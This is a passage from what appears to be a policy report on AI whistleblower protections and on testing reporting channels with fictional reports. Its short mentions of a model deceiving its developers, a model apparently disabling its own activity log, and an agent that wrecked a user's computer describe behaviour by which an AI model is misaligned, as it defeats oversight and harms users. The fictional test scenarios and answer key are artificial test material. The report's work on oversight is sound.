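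The law protects whistleblowers who reasonably believe that a catastrophic danger exists, even if no harm has occurred and their prediction never comes true. Some critics have described it as narrower than this. The Public Press lists reports made before harm occurs as "not protected", apart from accurate predictions of catastrophe. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, also overstates the law's limits when she says a whistleblower must be able to prove how much damage a risk would cause.

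The critics are right that the threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage is very high. LawAI observes that a risk of 49 deaths would not count, and neither would hundreds of deaths in separate incidents. By contrast, New York's general whistleblower law protects employees who report "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", with no minimum number of victims. A researcher in a company's New York office could therefore have more protection than a colleague doing the same job in San Francisco.

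A high threshold can also suppress reports that would have met it. One consultant in the ACFE and IIA survey advised companies to accept every concern and sort them afterwards, because employees who must first judge what qualifies often report nothing. Similarly, in the hospital studies, staff had not regarded most of the unreported harms as reportable.

### Europe and the US Congress

The European Commission's AI Office launched the *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* in November 2025. It accepts reports from anyone with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models, or of AI systems that the AI Office supervises. Contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies can use it as well as employees (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). Whistleblowers can write in any official EU language, attach documents and remain anonymous.

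Each sender gets a secure inbox through which the AI Office can ask questions without learning the sender's identity. The office promises to confirm receipt within seven working days, to say within 14 whether it can handle the case, and to report on its follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional cases. SB 53 sets no such deadlines for California's attorney general.

For the tool's first eight months, whistleblowers had to rely mainly on confidentiality, because the EU's Whistleblower Directive, which bans retaliation, did not automatically cover reports about the AI Act. Pingen wrote in January 2026 that the directive would cover them from 2 August, the day the AI Office started enforcing the act. The directive also protects whistleblowers' relatives, which SB 53 does not, and this matters because couples often both work for AI companies. But the directive works through the laws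 of EU countries, so it may do little for an engineer in California who uses the tool. The tool is also for reporting violations of the AI Act, so it is poorly suited to dangers that break no rule.

In the United States, no federal law specifically protects AI whistleblowers in private companies. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) on 15 May 2025, and the Senate referred it to a committee the same day. Legisletter's bill-tracking page, *S. 1792*, still listed that referral as the latest action in June 2026. That month, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. A separate draft, the Great American AI Act, also has whistleblower clauses. All of these were still proposals when Sayidali and colleagues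 wrote on 20 August.

Grassley's bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors, in any role, who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. They could report to a manager, a regulator, the attorney general or any member of Congress. A worker who suffered retaliation could win reinstatement and double back pay, and a company could not use a confidentiality agreement to cancel these rights. The bill sets no minimum number of deaths for a danger to qualify. Whistleblower protections for federal employees have used similar wording for decades, so courts have experience applying it.

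Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but find several gaps. The most worrying is that it protects reports of a danger only if the company has failed to respond to it appropriately. The bill does not define an appropriate response, and an employee often cannot see everything the company has done. A company could hold one meeting about the danger and later argue in court that the employee had no right to report it. Congress could defend the condition as a way to give companies a chance to fix problems first.

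The bill also leaves out people who work for independent testing organisations. A researcher there might discover that a developer had published only its favourable results, but would not be covered because they are neither the developer's employee nor its contractor. Experience with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law that protects people who report fraud at public companies, suggests that such gaps matter. Officials dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 complaints under that law, many because the whistleblower worked for a public company's private subsidiary. Congress closed that gap in 2010.

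### What companies have published

The law sets only a minimum, and each company's policy determines who opens a report and who investigates it. SB 53 requires developers to tell covered employees about their rights, but not to publish that policy.

OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in 2024, after the controversy over its exit agreements. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that OpenAI was the only one of seven leading developers to have published its full policy. Others may have done so since SB 53 took effect. Publication lets lawyers and former employees check a policy for hidden risks to employees who use it, such as a reporting channel run by the company's legal department, whose duty is to the company, but it doesn't show whether the company follows the policy.

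### Do internal channels work?

Most evidence on internal channels comes from research on corporate fraud, and some of it is unreliable. In a frequently cited experiment, James Hunton and Jacob Rose gave an allegation of wrongdoing by executives to 83 experienced members of audit committees, the board committees that oversee a company's accounts. According to the University of New Hampshire's *Anonymous Whistle-Blowing Systems Are Often Dysfunctional, New Research Finds*, the members found the allegation less credible when it was anonymous and devoted fewer resources to investigating it. The bias was worse when the allegation threatened directors' reputations.

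This result should carry very little weight. Bentley University, where Hunton taught, concluded in 2014 that he had fabricated data in other research, and journals have since retracted more than 30 of his papers. The worry is still reasonable, because an investigator who can't question the sender has less information. A two-way inbox like the AI Office's largely solves that problem. SB 53's monthly updates imply a similar channel, since a company can't update an anonymous employee without a way to reach them.

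The ACFE and IIA survey is more favourable to anonymity. At organisations that accepted anonymous reports, 46% of respondents rated their hotline very or extremely effective, compared with 27% at those that did not. Respondents also gave that rating more often to hotlines run entirely by an outside firm (54%) than to those run entirely by the organisation's own staff (39%). These ratings are opinions, and many respondents help to run the hotlines they rated. Organisations that allow anonymous reports may also do other things well, which could explain some of the difference.

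In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch used records of actual reports and found that companies whose employees made more internal reports later faced fewer lawsuits and paid smaller settlements. This suggests that a busy hotline isn't necessarily a sign of a bad company. But the finding is only a correlation, and well-managed companies may both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits for other reasons. The records also cover only the customers of one company that sells hotline services. Most complaints to corporate hotlines have little in common with a warning that a model is deceiving its developers, and a dangerous model may not lead to a lawsuit until it is too late to prevent the harm.

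### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, gives both sides' accounts.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", and that its work required a high degree of trust. It gave no further details of what they had done.

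The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said he was told he had been dismissed because of how he had communicated with METR, the nonprofit OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face hack. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored, and the researchers said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three said they feared that the company's internal and public statements about the dismissals had chilled its culture of open disagreement.

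Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared. A company can have good reasons to withhold information even from a safety organisation, for example if the information would help someone steal a model, but it could also use a confidentiality rule as a pretext.

The case does expose a gap in SB 53, which offers little protection for conversations with outside experts, even though they may be best able to judge whether a danger is real. METR is not among the recipients the law lists, so the protection for covered employees may not apply to what Korbak told METR, even if his account is entirely correct. His legal position would have been stronger if he had sent the same concerns to the attorney general, who probably knows much less about AI agents.

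It is much harder to tell whether the dismissals made other employees less willing to report. The researchers fear they did, which is plausible even if OpenAI acted in good faith. An employee who reads both accounts still can't tell which messages to METR weren't allowed, so the safest response is to say less. But the publicity could also encourage reporting by reminding employees that regulators have their own channels.

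Testing for a chilling effect at OpenAI would require the number of internal reports per employee before and after October, and ideally the same figures from other AI companies. A drop only at OpenAI would be some evidence of a chilling effect, but it could also mean that the company had fewer problems or had lost the employees most inclined to speak up.

### Interpreting silence

A company's anonymous channel might receive no reports in a year because nobody had a serious concern, or because employees were afraid or had never heard of the channel. Employees may also have raised their concerns with a manager, which could be a sign that the company is working well.

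Silence is weak evidence of safety unless employees are likely to report what they see. Imagine that ten employees each have a serious concern, and that each independently has a 10% chance of using the channel. The chance that it receives nothing is:

0.9^10 = 0.35, or 35%

If ten employees each had a 30% chance of reporting a harm, and each decided independently, the chance of receiving no reports would be about 3%. In practice employees influence one another, so a single dismissal could silence all ten, and the true chance of receiving no reports could be higher.

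The missing number is the share of people with a concern who report it. An independent, confidential survey could estimate it by asking employees whether they saw something in the past year that they thought someone should report, and what they did about it. If 25 of 500 employees had seen something and five had used the channel, the share would be 20%. Other figures would help to explain it:

| Figure | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
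|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the channel | Whether people know where to go | They may know about it and distrust it |
| Trust in the channel | Whether people expect a fair hearing | Employees may not answer a company's own survey honestly |
| Reports per employee | Changes over time and differences between companies | It rises with more problems or with more trust |
| Share of reports that are anonymous | Whether people are willing to give their names | It can rise because people fear managers more or trust the software more |
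| Time to answer | Whether anyone is reading the reports | A quick acknowledgement is not an investigation |
| Retaliation complaints | Whether people suffer for reporting | Victims may be too afraid to complain |

Companies rarely collect most of these figures. In the ACFE and IIA survey, 66% of executives and directors said their organisation assessed its hotline by the number of complaints, which is the least informative figure on its own. 25% said it tracked the share of complaints that were anonymous, 13% the number per employee and 13% reports of retaliation. 11% said it checked whether complaints changed after training or a publicity campaign, although this is one of the easiest ways to find out whether employees had been silent because they didn't know about the hotline.

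A company could report a fast response time while ignoring the reports it finds awkward. Outsiders can check this by sending fictional reports, as the researcher Eugene Soltes did with corporate hotlines.

From January 2027, California's attorney general must publish a yearly anonymized summary of the reports from covered employees that the office has reviewed. It will be the state's first official count of its kind, but it will not include reports that stay inside companies. SB 53 already requires large developers to share those reports with their directors every quarter, so giving the attorney general the totals, the number of covered employees and the typical response time would take little extra work. The state could combine the figures across companies before publishing them, because a count of one or two reports from a small safety team could help a manager identify who sent them.

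## What fictional test reports have revealed

A mystery report is a realistic fictional report that a tester sends to a channel without telling the people who handle reports. Because the tester knows what they sent and when, they can count a report that bounces, disappears or gets the wrong answer as a failure even if the channel has no record of it.

A mystery report can show whether a channel accepts the report, records it and gets it to someone who can act. It can't show how often real people notice problems or decide to report them, because it starts with someone who has already done both.

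### Corporate hotlines

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires companies listed on American stock exchanges to give employees a way to raise accounting concerns anonymously. Prosecutors may also treat a company more leniently if it had an effective hotline at the time of an offence. Eugene Soltes, a professor at Harvard Business School, noted in *The Difficulty of Being Good* (2018) that regulators had not historically checked whether the hotlines worked, and he decided to check himself.

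He started with 3,643 listed companies, kept the 685 that belonged to two stock-market indexes of large and medium-sized firms, and drew 250 of those at random. He then ran two tests. In the first, he tried to reach the firms' hotlines by following the web links and calling the telephone lines. On each call, he said he wanted to make an anonymous report and, once told he could, said he would call back later.

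In the second test, he sent nearly 250 firms four messages each, on these subjects:

- A city council member wants to use the company's car park for his child's school. He could influence future zoning decisions that affect the company.
- A supervisor suggests holding back some invoices to protect the quarter's budget.
- A photograph shows a colleague at a neo-Nazi rally holding a swastika sign, and the sender is afraid to work with this person.
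- A manager gives a client's account to the employees who drank with the client. The sender doesn't drink, for religious reasons.

Soltes based the scenarios on trade magazines and press reports, then showed drafts to compliance officers at firms outside the sample. The officers found the first versions too precise and too neatly formatted to resemble real reports, so he made them more casual. He sent the messages in random order over two months so that no firm would receive several within a few days. He checked for a reply about two weeks after each message, ignoring automatic acknowledgements.

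He had also planned to report the scenarios by telephone, but dropped this after a pilot. The people who answered varied widely in how accurately they wrote down the same story, so each firm would have been responding to a different report. He could have corrected their notes during the call, but most real callers wouldn't, and he expected some of these calls to take more than 30 minutes. One firm's line also cut off two of his calls, after 11 and 13 minutes, both while the operator was finding a PIN he could use to follow up. He could not tell whether this was a coincidence.

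The study used only web forms and email, which made the comparison between firms fairer. But this left out phone calls, where real reports lose information, even though the telephone is one of the two most common kinds of hotline. So the study can't show how much of a caller's story reaches the firm.

The wording of the messages was a compromise with the university's lawyers, who worried that a firm might claim damages for fraudulent misrepresentation. Each message asked for guidance about something that could become misconduct and did not accuse anyone. The messages used words such as "suppose". If a form required Soltes to state his connection to the firm, he chose the default option of employee, then added that he wished to ask anonymously without giving his actual position. He also agreed not to publish the firms' names and did not answer their follow-up questions.

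These precautions made it unlikely that a firm would spend much money looking for a culprit who didn't exist. They also made the test reports milder than many real ones, because a question about lending out a car park threatens nobody. An employee who accuses a senior executive of hiding a failed safety test might get a very different response.

#### What the hotlines did

A fifth of the firms had at least one obstacle on their telephone, web or email hotline. Soltes found 12 kinds, including disconnected telephone lines, web addresses that led to an error page, and emails that bounced. Some obstacles undermined anonymity. One firm's "anonymous" mailbox accepted messages only from identifiable company accounts. At another, the employee who answered told the caller he had the wrong number, then used caller ID to ring him back and offer to take an anonymous report.

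The 20% could be too low, because he could not test 19 firms that put their hotline details behind a login or otherwise out of reach. But it can include firms that employees could still reach, because a firm with a dead telephone line counted as having an obstacle even if its web form worked.

Soltes suspects most of the broken hotlines once worked and then deteriorated without anyone noticing. This is plausible, since outside contractors ran more than 90% of the telephone hotlines, and two contractors ran more than 90% of the web forms. Oddly, firms that appeared to have stronger financial controls were more likely to have obstacles. He suggests fewer people may use the hotlines at such firms. If so, a hotline that receives few or no reports at a well-run company may be broken.

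The second test had more encouraging results, with more than 90% of firms replying within two weeks. Firms failed to reply to 7.5% of the messages about invoices, 11.2% of those about drinking and 11.6% of those about the rally, differences small enough to be due to chance. Soltes concludes that critics exaggerate when they say that firms routinely ignore complaints.

That is fair, but a reply is a minimal standard. Most firms asked for more information, which he never supplied, so the exchanges ended there. Some of the failures may also have been miscounted, because he classed a firm as unresponsive if it closed an inquiry without writing back, even if it had first looked into the matter and found nothing wrong.

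The answers are more worrying than the response rate. Of the 46 firms that answered the car park question directly, without asking for more details, 52% said yes. (ProMarket, a University of Chicago blog, wrongly reports this as 52% of all firms that received the question.) One firm saw the request as a chance to be "a good steward to the community", while another said its anti-bribery policy specifically prohibited it. When asked about the invoices, one firm described the practice as "a form of financial fraud" and another as "simply managing cash flow". Two firms sent the question to human resources.

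Some of this disagreement is reasonable, because the message about invoices was deliberately vague and firms have different policies. But the answer also seemed to depend on who replied. A reply signed by a named person had an 18% chance of treating the invoices as serious, compared with 4% for other replies. This may be because people take more care over answers they have to sign, or because firms assign a named person only to messages they already consider serious, but the study can't separate these explanations.

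Sending test messages also can't show whether firms investigate the reports they receive. Soltes quotes an audit manager at the security company ADT, whose hotline received more than 100 allegations of fraud a year. According to the manager, nobody adequately investigated the ones with usable information before 2014. More than seven calls over two years concerned one scheme, which cost the company more than $100,000. Acting on the first call might have limited the loss to $7,000. A hotline like that could still have passed the test by answering all four messages promptly.

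The average firm in the sample was worth about $32 billion, roughly five times the average for listed companies. Large firms are more likely to have a dedicated compliance department, so the sample probably makes corporate hotlines look better than they generally are.

#### The published version

The final version, *Paper Versus Practice* (Soltes, 2020), keeps the figures of 20% and 12 kinds of obstacle but shifts the emphasis. In the abstract of the 2018 draft, Soltes wrote that most firms responded in a timely manner. The final abstract gives much the same result as approximately 10% of firms not doing so. The introduction now describes the channel itself as broken in "some" instances, rather than "many" as in the draft.

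The new abstract also leaves out one of the draft's main findings, that 13% of firms explicitly discouraged anonymous reports and that firms with weaker controls or more past violations were more likely to do so. The figures for obstacles and replies appear in both versions, so they are safer to rely on than this finding.

### Wage complaints

Soltes could see only the firm's first reply. Investigators at GAO, the congressional audit office that traced device reports in the 1980s, saw more by posing as both the person making the complaint and the party it was about.

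The Labor Department's Wage and Hour Division enforces American laws on minimum wages, overtime and child labour. Undercover investigators called its offices posing as workers with ten common complaints. When the division's staff followed up, other investigators answered as the employers, using scripts based on real cases. Some of these fictional employers agreed to pay and then didn't, and others refused. Kutz and Meyer (2009) presented the results to Congress in *Department Of Labor*.

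The division successfully investigated one of the ten cases. Two workers had complained separately about the same employer in California. Staff noticed the connection, opened an investigation and visited the employer's address. They found that the address was bogus and properly closed the case.

The other nine complaints went wrong in different ways. A shop clerk in Miami left seven messages that nobody returned, and two of the clerk's calls during business hours reached a recording that said the office was closed. A dishwasher owed overtime was told that an investigation would not begin for eight to ten months. A janitor in Maryland called four times to ask about his complaint. When he reached the investigator who had taken it, she had no record of it and suggested that he find another job before complaining about his employer.

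The division said child labour complaints were its top priority, but it had still done nothing four months after an anonymous caller reported that children were operating heavy machinery at a Californian meat packer during school hours.

In one case, a GAO investigator posed as a Texan who mowed lawns for less than the minimum wage. An investigator from the division told him that it had no jurisdiction because his employer's revenue was too low, and claimed to have checked this in a tax authority database. But the division had no access to such a database, and the employer had never filed a tax return because it didn't exist. A real worker would have had little reason to doubt the answer. GAO could prove it was false only because its investigators had invented the employer.

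The division's own records made its handling of the complaints look much better. Staff did not record five of the ten complaints in the database, and they entered two others as "agreed to pay" even though the workers had called to say they hadn't received the money. Under a written policy, many offices were not supposed to record failed attempts to settle a complaint by telephone. GAO had also drawn a random sample of 115 such cases from the database, and then learned in interviews that many of the failures had never been entered. A larger sample from the database could not have corrected for these omissions.

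Ten complaints are too few to estimate how often the division failed nationally. GAO called offices that handled 13% of the division's cases, and it did not choose those offices at random. Even in a random sample, nine failures in ten complaints would be consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%. The scripts were also demanding, and the division would have looked better if the fictional employers had paid after the first call.

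The nine cases were also not equally bad. In one, staff promptly called an employer who admitted underpaying a receptionist but refused to pay the back wages. The investigator told the receptionist he could sue and suggested he ask his congressman to get the division more resources. The outcome was poor for the worker, but it shows too few staff and too little willingness to go to court more than a failure to handle the report.

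The test was persuasive partly because GAO combined it with evidence about real workers. GAO found 20 real cases, affecting at least 1,160 workers, in which the division had investigated inadequately. It also found that the division often investigated adequately once staff had recorded and assigned a complaint, which suggests that much of the damage happened at intake. The Labor Department responded by hiring 250 inspectors, according to ISHN's *Critical GAO findings spur Labor Department to hire 250 Wage and Hour*. In a June 2009 follow-up report, *Wage and Hour Division Needs Improved Investigative Processes*, GAO argued that the division should be able to suspend the legal time limit on claims, which matters when a complaint can wait for months.

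### Urgent reports of disease

In 2003 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended that local health departments be able to receive urgent disease reports at any hour and have a trained professional respond within 30 minutes. A doctor might need to make such a report after seeing the first patient in an outbreak or a bioterrorist attack. The CDC did not explain how a department could check whether it met the standard.

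RAND, an American research organisation, developed test calls for this purpose and published instructions in *Test to Evaluate Public Health Disease Reporting Systems*, by Dausey, Lurie and colleagues. It first tried the calls on 19 departments chosen for convenience. Some responded far more quickly and consistently than others. Staff seemed unsure what to ask the caller, what advice to give and what to do after hanging up.

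David Dausey, who led the study, told ASIS International's *Reporting of Potential Health Problems Examined* (2005) that many health workers were reluctant to pass on suspicious symptoms because they feared seeming alarmist, even when the symptoms should have troubled anyone with clinical knowledge. Hospital staff and doctors gave similar reasons for not reporting, so this fear can stop one person from sending a report and another from passing it on.

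A larger test followed in *Improving and Enhancing Telephone-based Disease Surveillance Systems in Local Health Departments* (2007). Dausey, Chandra and colleagues divided local health departments into 16 groups by region and population and drew a random sample of 74. They left out departments that served fewer than 7,200 people, where one person often takes all the calls and knows nearly every local doctor.

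Each department's director agreed to the test, but the researchers asked them not to warn their staff. Over three to four months, callers with disposable mobile phones posed as doctors or nurses with an urgent case. They said the case was confidential and they could discuss it only with a trained public health professional. Once they reached the right person, they revealed that the call was a test. RAND's *Live Operators Crucial Factor for Public Health Department Disease-Reporting Hotlines* (2008) reports 596 calls, or about eight per department.

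Only 31% of departments met the CDC's guideline, according to CIDRAP's *Study finds live operators are key disease hotline success*. It took an average of 63 minutes to reach a professional.

The 31% is a strict measure, because a single slow response was enough for a department to fail. Suppose a department responds in time to 85% of calls, and that each call is independent of the others. Its chance of passing all eight is:

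0.85^8 = 0.27, or 27%

So most departments could have responded in time to most calls and still failed. The strict standard makes sense for an outbreak, where a single mishandled call may be the one that matters. For a channel that receives thousands of routine complaints, the share of reports handled properly would be more informative.

Departments did best when a live person answered the first call, both during and after business hours. Automated systems did badly after hours. This is a correlation, and departments that can afford live operators may be better staffed in other ways. But live answering plausibly helps, because an operator who can't reach the specialist on duty can try someone else, while a voicemail goes unheard until somebody checks it.

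The test has two weaknesses. Directors who expected to do badly had a reason to decline, and the researchers replaced those who declined, so the true share that met the guideline may have been below 31%. Calls also ended just as the professional came to the telephone, to keep staff from chasing an outbreak that didn't exist. The larger test therefore measured only speed, although the pilot had found that staff often did not know what to do with a report.

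### AI-made nude images on X

The most relevant test for AI harm concerns sexual deepfakes, images in which AI makes someone appear nude or in a sexual act. *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether X, formerly Twitter, removes such images when someone reports them.

X offered two ways to report intimate images shared without consent. Victims could report a violation of X's own policy against such images, or they could file a copyright claim under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which requires platforms to remove copied material promptly after a valid notice. Some victims can use the copyright route because a person who takes a nude photograph of themselves usually owns the copyright.

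The researchers generated five images of nude women and checked with facial-recognition software and reverse image searches that none resembled a real person. They posted all five images from each of ten new accounts, making 50 posts. After waiting to see whether X would remove any posts unprompted, they reported those from five of the accounts as non-consensual nudity and those from the other five as copyright violations. In the nudity reports they wrote "This is a photo of me", and in the copyright reports they claimed to own the photograph. In both, they said they did not consent to its being posted and asked X to remove it immediately.

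| Route | Images reported | Removed within 21 days | Time to removal | Effect on the accounts that posted them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | 25 | 25 | 13 to 25 hours | All five temporarily suspended |
| Non-consensual nudity | 25 | 0 | Never | None |

The 25 reports on each route were not fully independent. X handled the copyright reports in batches, removing all the images of one woman within minutes of each other, so it may have made only about five separate decisions on each route. X removed nothing on the other route. If those 25 reports were independent, the true removal rate there could be as high as about 11%, but with only five independent decisions it could be as high as 45%. Even then, the difference between the routes is unlikely to be due to chance. If X had removed five of the ten batches at random, the chance that they would be exactly the five copyright batches is 1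 in 252.

The contrast is harder to explain. In *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online* (Hindi, 2026), Li, who led the study, says that X responds "to legal pressure, not to their own stated policies". Legal pressure is probably the main reason, since a platform that ignores a copyright notice risks being sued. But the copyright reports were also easier to check. The copyright form required a link to the original image and a legal statement, and in a trial run X had asked for more information when that statement was too brief. For the nudity reports, X had to judge whether the sender was the woman in the picture and, because the site allows consensual pornography, whether she had consented.

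Li and colleagues also note that the nudity form required official identification and the copyright form did not. A fictional woman has no genuine passport, so X could have regarded the nudity reports as incomplete. If so, it should have asked for the missing document, as it asked for more detail when the copyright statement was too short, rather than leaving the reports unanswered for three weeks.

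The study covers one platform and images of young white women. The posts averaged about eight views each, and X might act faster on an image that is spreading. The messages did not say that the images were AI-made, so the test shows how X handled reports of intimate images in general, not whether its staff could recognise a deepfake.

Victims can't simply switch to the copyright form. The person in a deepfake usually didn't make the picture and may own no rights in it. X also passes the complainant's name, email and street address to the account that posted the image, which could be dangerous if the account belongs to an abusive former partner. A companion paper, *A Law of One's Own* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), argues that copyright law is an ineffective remedy for this kind of abuse.

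#### What has changed since

The Take It Down Act of 2025 gives victims a legal claim of their own. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to remove intimate images, including deepfakes, within 48 hours of a valid request from the person depicted. As Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* explains, they must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove duplicates. In their trial runs, Li and colleagues also found that reporting one copy of an image left identical copies online, a problem this requirement would help with.

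The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the act, can seek penalties of $53,088 per violation. It wrote to more than a dozen companies, including X, before the deadline, according to CTV News' *US enforces law to crack down on sexual deepfakes*. If a platform doesn't answer a victim's request within 48 hours, the victim can complain to the FTC on a dedicated website (FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026)).

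Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* describes a review of 16 apps and platforms in the week before the deadline. The reviewers found some way to report deepfakes on all but one, Apple's App Store. X had added an option that names the act, but it already had a form in 2024. Nobody appears to have repeated the 2024 test since the law took effect, so there is no comparable evidence on whether X now removes what people report.

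A repeat of the test would need to include some reports that X ought to reject, which the first test could leave out. If researchers sent only justified reports, a platform that deleted everything would get a perfect score. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, told Indicator that the law's short deadlines, large fines and immunity for mistaken removals encourage platforms to delete whatever anyone reports. She worries that people will use the law against sex workers, trans people and political speech. Critics of a repeat might object that a fictional woman can't make a valid request, because the law gives the person depicted the right to request removal.

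### Comparing the tests

| Test | Size | Measure of success | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate hotlines (Soltes) | Nearly 250 firms, four messages each | A reachable hotline, and a reply within two weeks | 20% had an obstacle; over 90% replied | Cannot show whether firms investigate |
| Wage complaints (Kutz and Meyer) | 10 complaints | A proper response to the complaint | 1 of 10 | Few cases, not chosen at random |
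| Urgent disease reports (Dausey and colleagues) | 74 departments, 596 calls | A trained professional within 30 minutes | 31% of departments | Stops before anyone handles the case |
| Nude images on X (Li and colleagues) | 50 images | Removal within 21 days | 25 of 25 by copyright, 0 of 25 by nudity policy | One platform, few separate decisions |

A channel's score depends heavily on how far the tester follows the report, which explains much of the difference between the corporate hotlines' good results and the wage division's very poor ones. Soltes stopped at the first reply. If GAO had done the same, several of its failures would have looked like successes, including the case of the painter in Texas whose employer promised an investigator that he would pay.

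The most common failure was a contact channel that did not work. Emails bounced, web links led nowhere, and an office played a message saying it was closed when it was open. These faults are easy to fix, but the people who could fix them rarely find out because they don't use the public address to contact their own office. Another recurring problem was that the person who received the report did not know what to do with it. The employee who told Soltes he had the wrong number was answering the company's official hotline, and the health workers in RAND's pilot were answering the line that doctors were supposed to call in an emergency.

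Some of these failures could have been found without fictional reports. The wage division's managers could have seen the backlog in their own files, and calling a few workers would have revealed that cases marked "agreed to pay" had ended without payment. Victims of intimate-image abuse had complained about slow removals long before anyone ran an experiment.

Some failures would have been almost impossible to find without a fictional report. When an emailed report bounces, only the sender knows, and they may never mention it. Researchers can show that firms give opposite answers to the same question only by sending it to each firm, which real employees never do. If X removes more of the images that real people report under copyright law than of those they report another way, the people using copyright law could have stronger cases or better lawyers. Li and colleagues could rule that out because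 they reported the same five pictures both ways.

Mystery reports probably make channels look better than they are, because testers are more persistent than ordinary people. Few clerks owed one paycheck would leave seven messages. Testers also know which form to use, have their facts ready and aren't afraid of losing their jobs. But mystery reports can make channels look worse than they are when testers refuse to answer follow-up questions, since a firm may reasonably drop a vague message from someone who has stopped replying.

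The tests also suggest that requiring an organisation to have a channel achieves less than holding it accountable for how it handles each report. Sarbanes-Oxley requires companies to provide a hotline, but nobody checked that the hotlines worked, and a fifth of them had an obstacle. Copyright law gives platforms a reason to act on every valid notice, and X acted on all 25 test notices. This evidence is thin because it covers only two laws and one platform, but the distinction matters for California's AI portal, where the law does not require anyone to read the public's reports.

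## How to test an AI reporting channel with fictional reports

The experiment on X appears to be the only published test of this kind that involves AI harm, and it covered one platform. But the earlier tests provide most of the steps that a regulator, auditor or company could follow. Steps without a precedent are proposals, and a tester should try them in a small pilot first.

| Step | Precedent |
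|---|---|
| Draw channels at random, or test all of them if there are few | Soltes; RAND's calls to health departments |
| Base scenarios on real cases and ask experienced outsiders to check them | Soltes; Kutz and Meyer used real cases |
| Vary severity, clarity, language and type of reporter | Partial: Kutz and Meyer included a Spanish-speaking worker |
| Include borderline and out-of-scope reports | None for a reporting channel |
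| Write down the correct handling before sending anything | Partial: RAND used the CDC's 30-minute limit |
| Send reports in random order and at random times | Partial: Soltes randomised the order |
| Compare the replies with the channel's own records | Kutz and Meyer |
| Reveal the test | RAND's callers |
| Remove the test reports from the data | None |

### Writing the scenarios

Fictional reports must be rare enough to pass unnoticed. An office that receives 600 reports a year could probably absorb 60 more, but they would double the workload of one that receives 60. Soltes left small firms out of his study partly because several inquiries would have looked strange to them. He also avoided sending any firm several messages about its accounts, since fewer than 2% of real hotline reports concern accounting, auditing or financial reporting. On a channel that receives few reports, a tester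 could send one every two months. That would be enough to find a dead link, but not to estimate how often staff make mistakes.

Most scenarios should resemble what the channel really receives, with some difficult ones added. These examples are for an imaginary state office that accepts any report of harm or danger from AI:

| Fictional report | What it tests | Correct handling |
|---|---|---|
| A pharmacist caught an allergy that an AI scribe had left out of a note | A clear near miss from a professional | Record it and send it to the medical team within a week |
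| A father writes in Spanish that his daughter has dropped her friends since she began talking to a chatbot every night | A slow harm with no date | Accept it without a date and reply in Spanish |
| "The AI wrecked my computer" | A report too vague to classify | Ask which product it was and what it did |
| A contractor suspects that a model switched off its own activity log, and wants to stay anonymous | A severe but uncertain danger | Get it to a specialist the same day and protect the contractor's identity |
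| A chatbot company charged a customer twice | An out-of-scope complaint | Suggest a consumer agency and don't count it as an AI incident |

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) mentions a real case like the wrecked computer, in which an AI agent with remote access to a user's machine made changes that left it unusable. The paper argues that to explain such an event, investigators need logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system and information about the tools the agent used. Few members of the public will volunteer all this, so staff should ask for it. The test can stop once they do, so the tester doesn't have to forge a log.

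To check whether language affects how a report is handled, a tester could send equivalent stories in two languages. GAO's Spanish-speaking laundromat worker waited two weeks for a call from an investigator who spoke her language, but GAO did not send the same complaint in English, so nobody can tell how much of the delay was due to language. The details of the two stories should differ, because an office may have good reason to close near-copies. The EU's Whistleblower Directive, in the version published by the European Union (2024), lets authorities close repetitive reports that add nothing meaningful to a case they have already dealt with.

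Choosing which company to name is also hard. GAO invented employers, and a tester could invent a small firm that sells AI scribes. But an invented frontier developer wouldn't be convincing, because only a few companies train frontier models and officials know who they are. Naming a real developer without its consent would put a false accusation in government files. The tester should either get that consent or write as someone who won't name the company until the office explains how it protects people's identities.

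### Deciding what counts as correct

The tester should write an answer key before sending the reports and give a copy to someone outside the project. Otherwise it is too easy to read a plausible reply and decide that it was good enough.

Most of the key should come from the channel's own rules. If the rules don't cover a common situation, that gap is already a finding. For whistleblower channels in the EU, the directive sets several criteria. Authorities must keep a record of every report. Staff who receive a report by the wrong route must promptly forward it, unaltered, to the people responsible. An authority without the power to deal with a report must pass it to one that has that power, and tell the sender.

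Borderline reports may have no single correct answer. Experts disagreed over whether the Hugging Face hack met California's definition, so it would be unfair to fail an official for taking either side. Three specialists could classify each scenario independently before the test, and any classification they agree on would go into the answer key. For the remaining scenarios, the test can check whether different employees classify equivalent reports the same way and record their reasons.

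Each report then gets up to six scores:

| Measure | A report passes if | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The published form, address or telephone line works | The tester's log |
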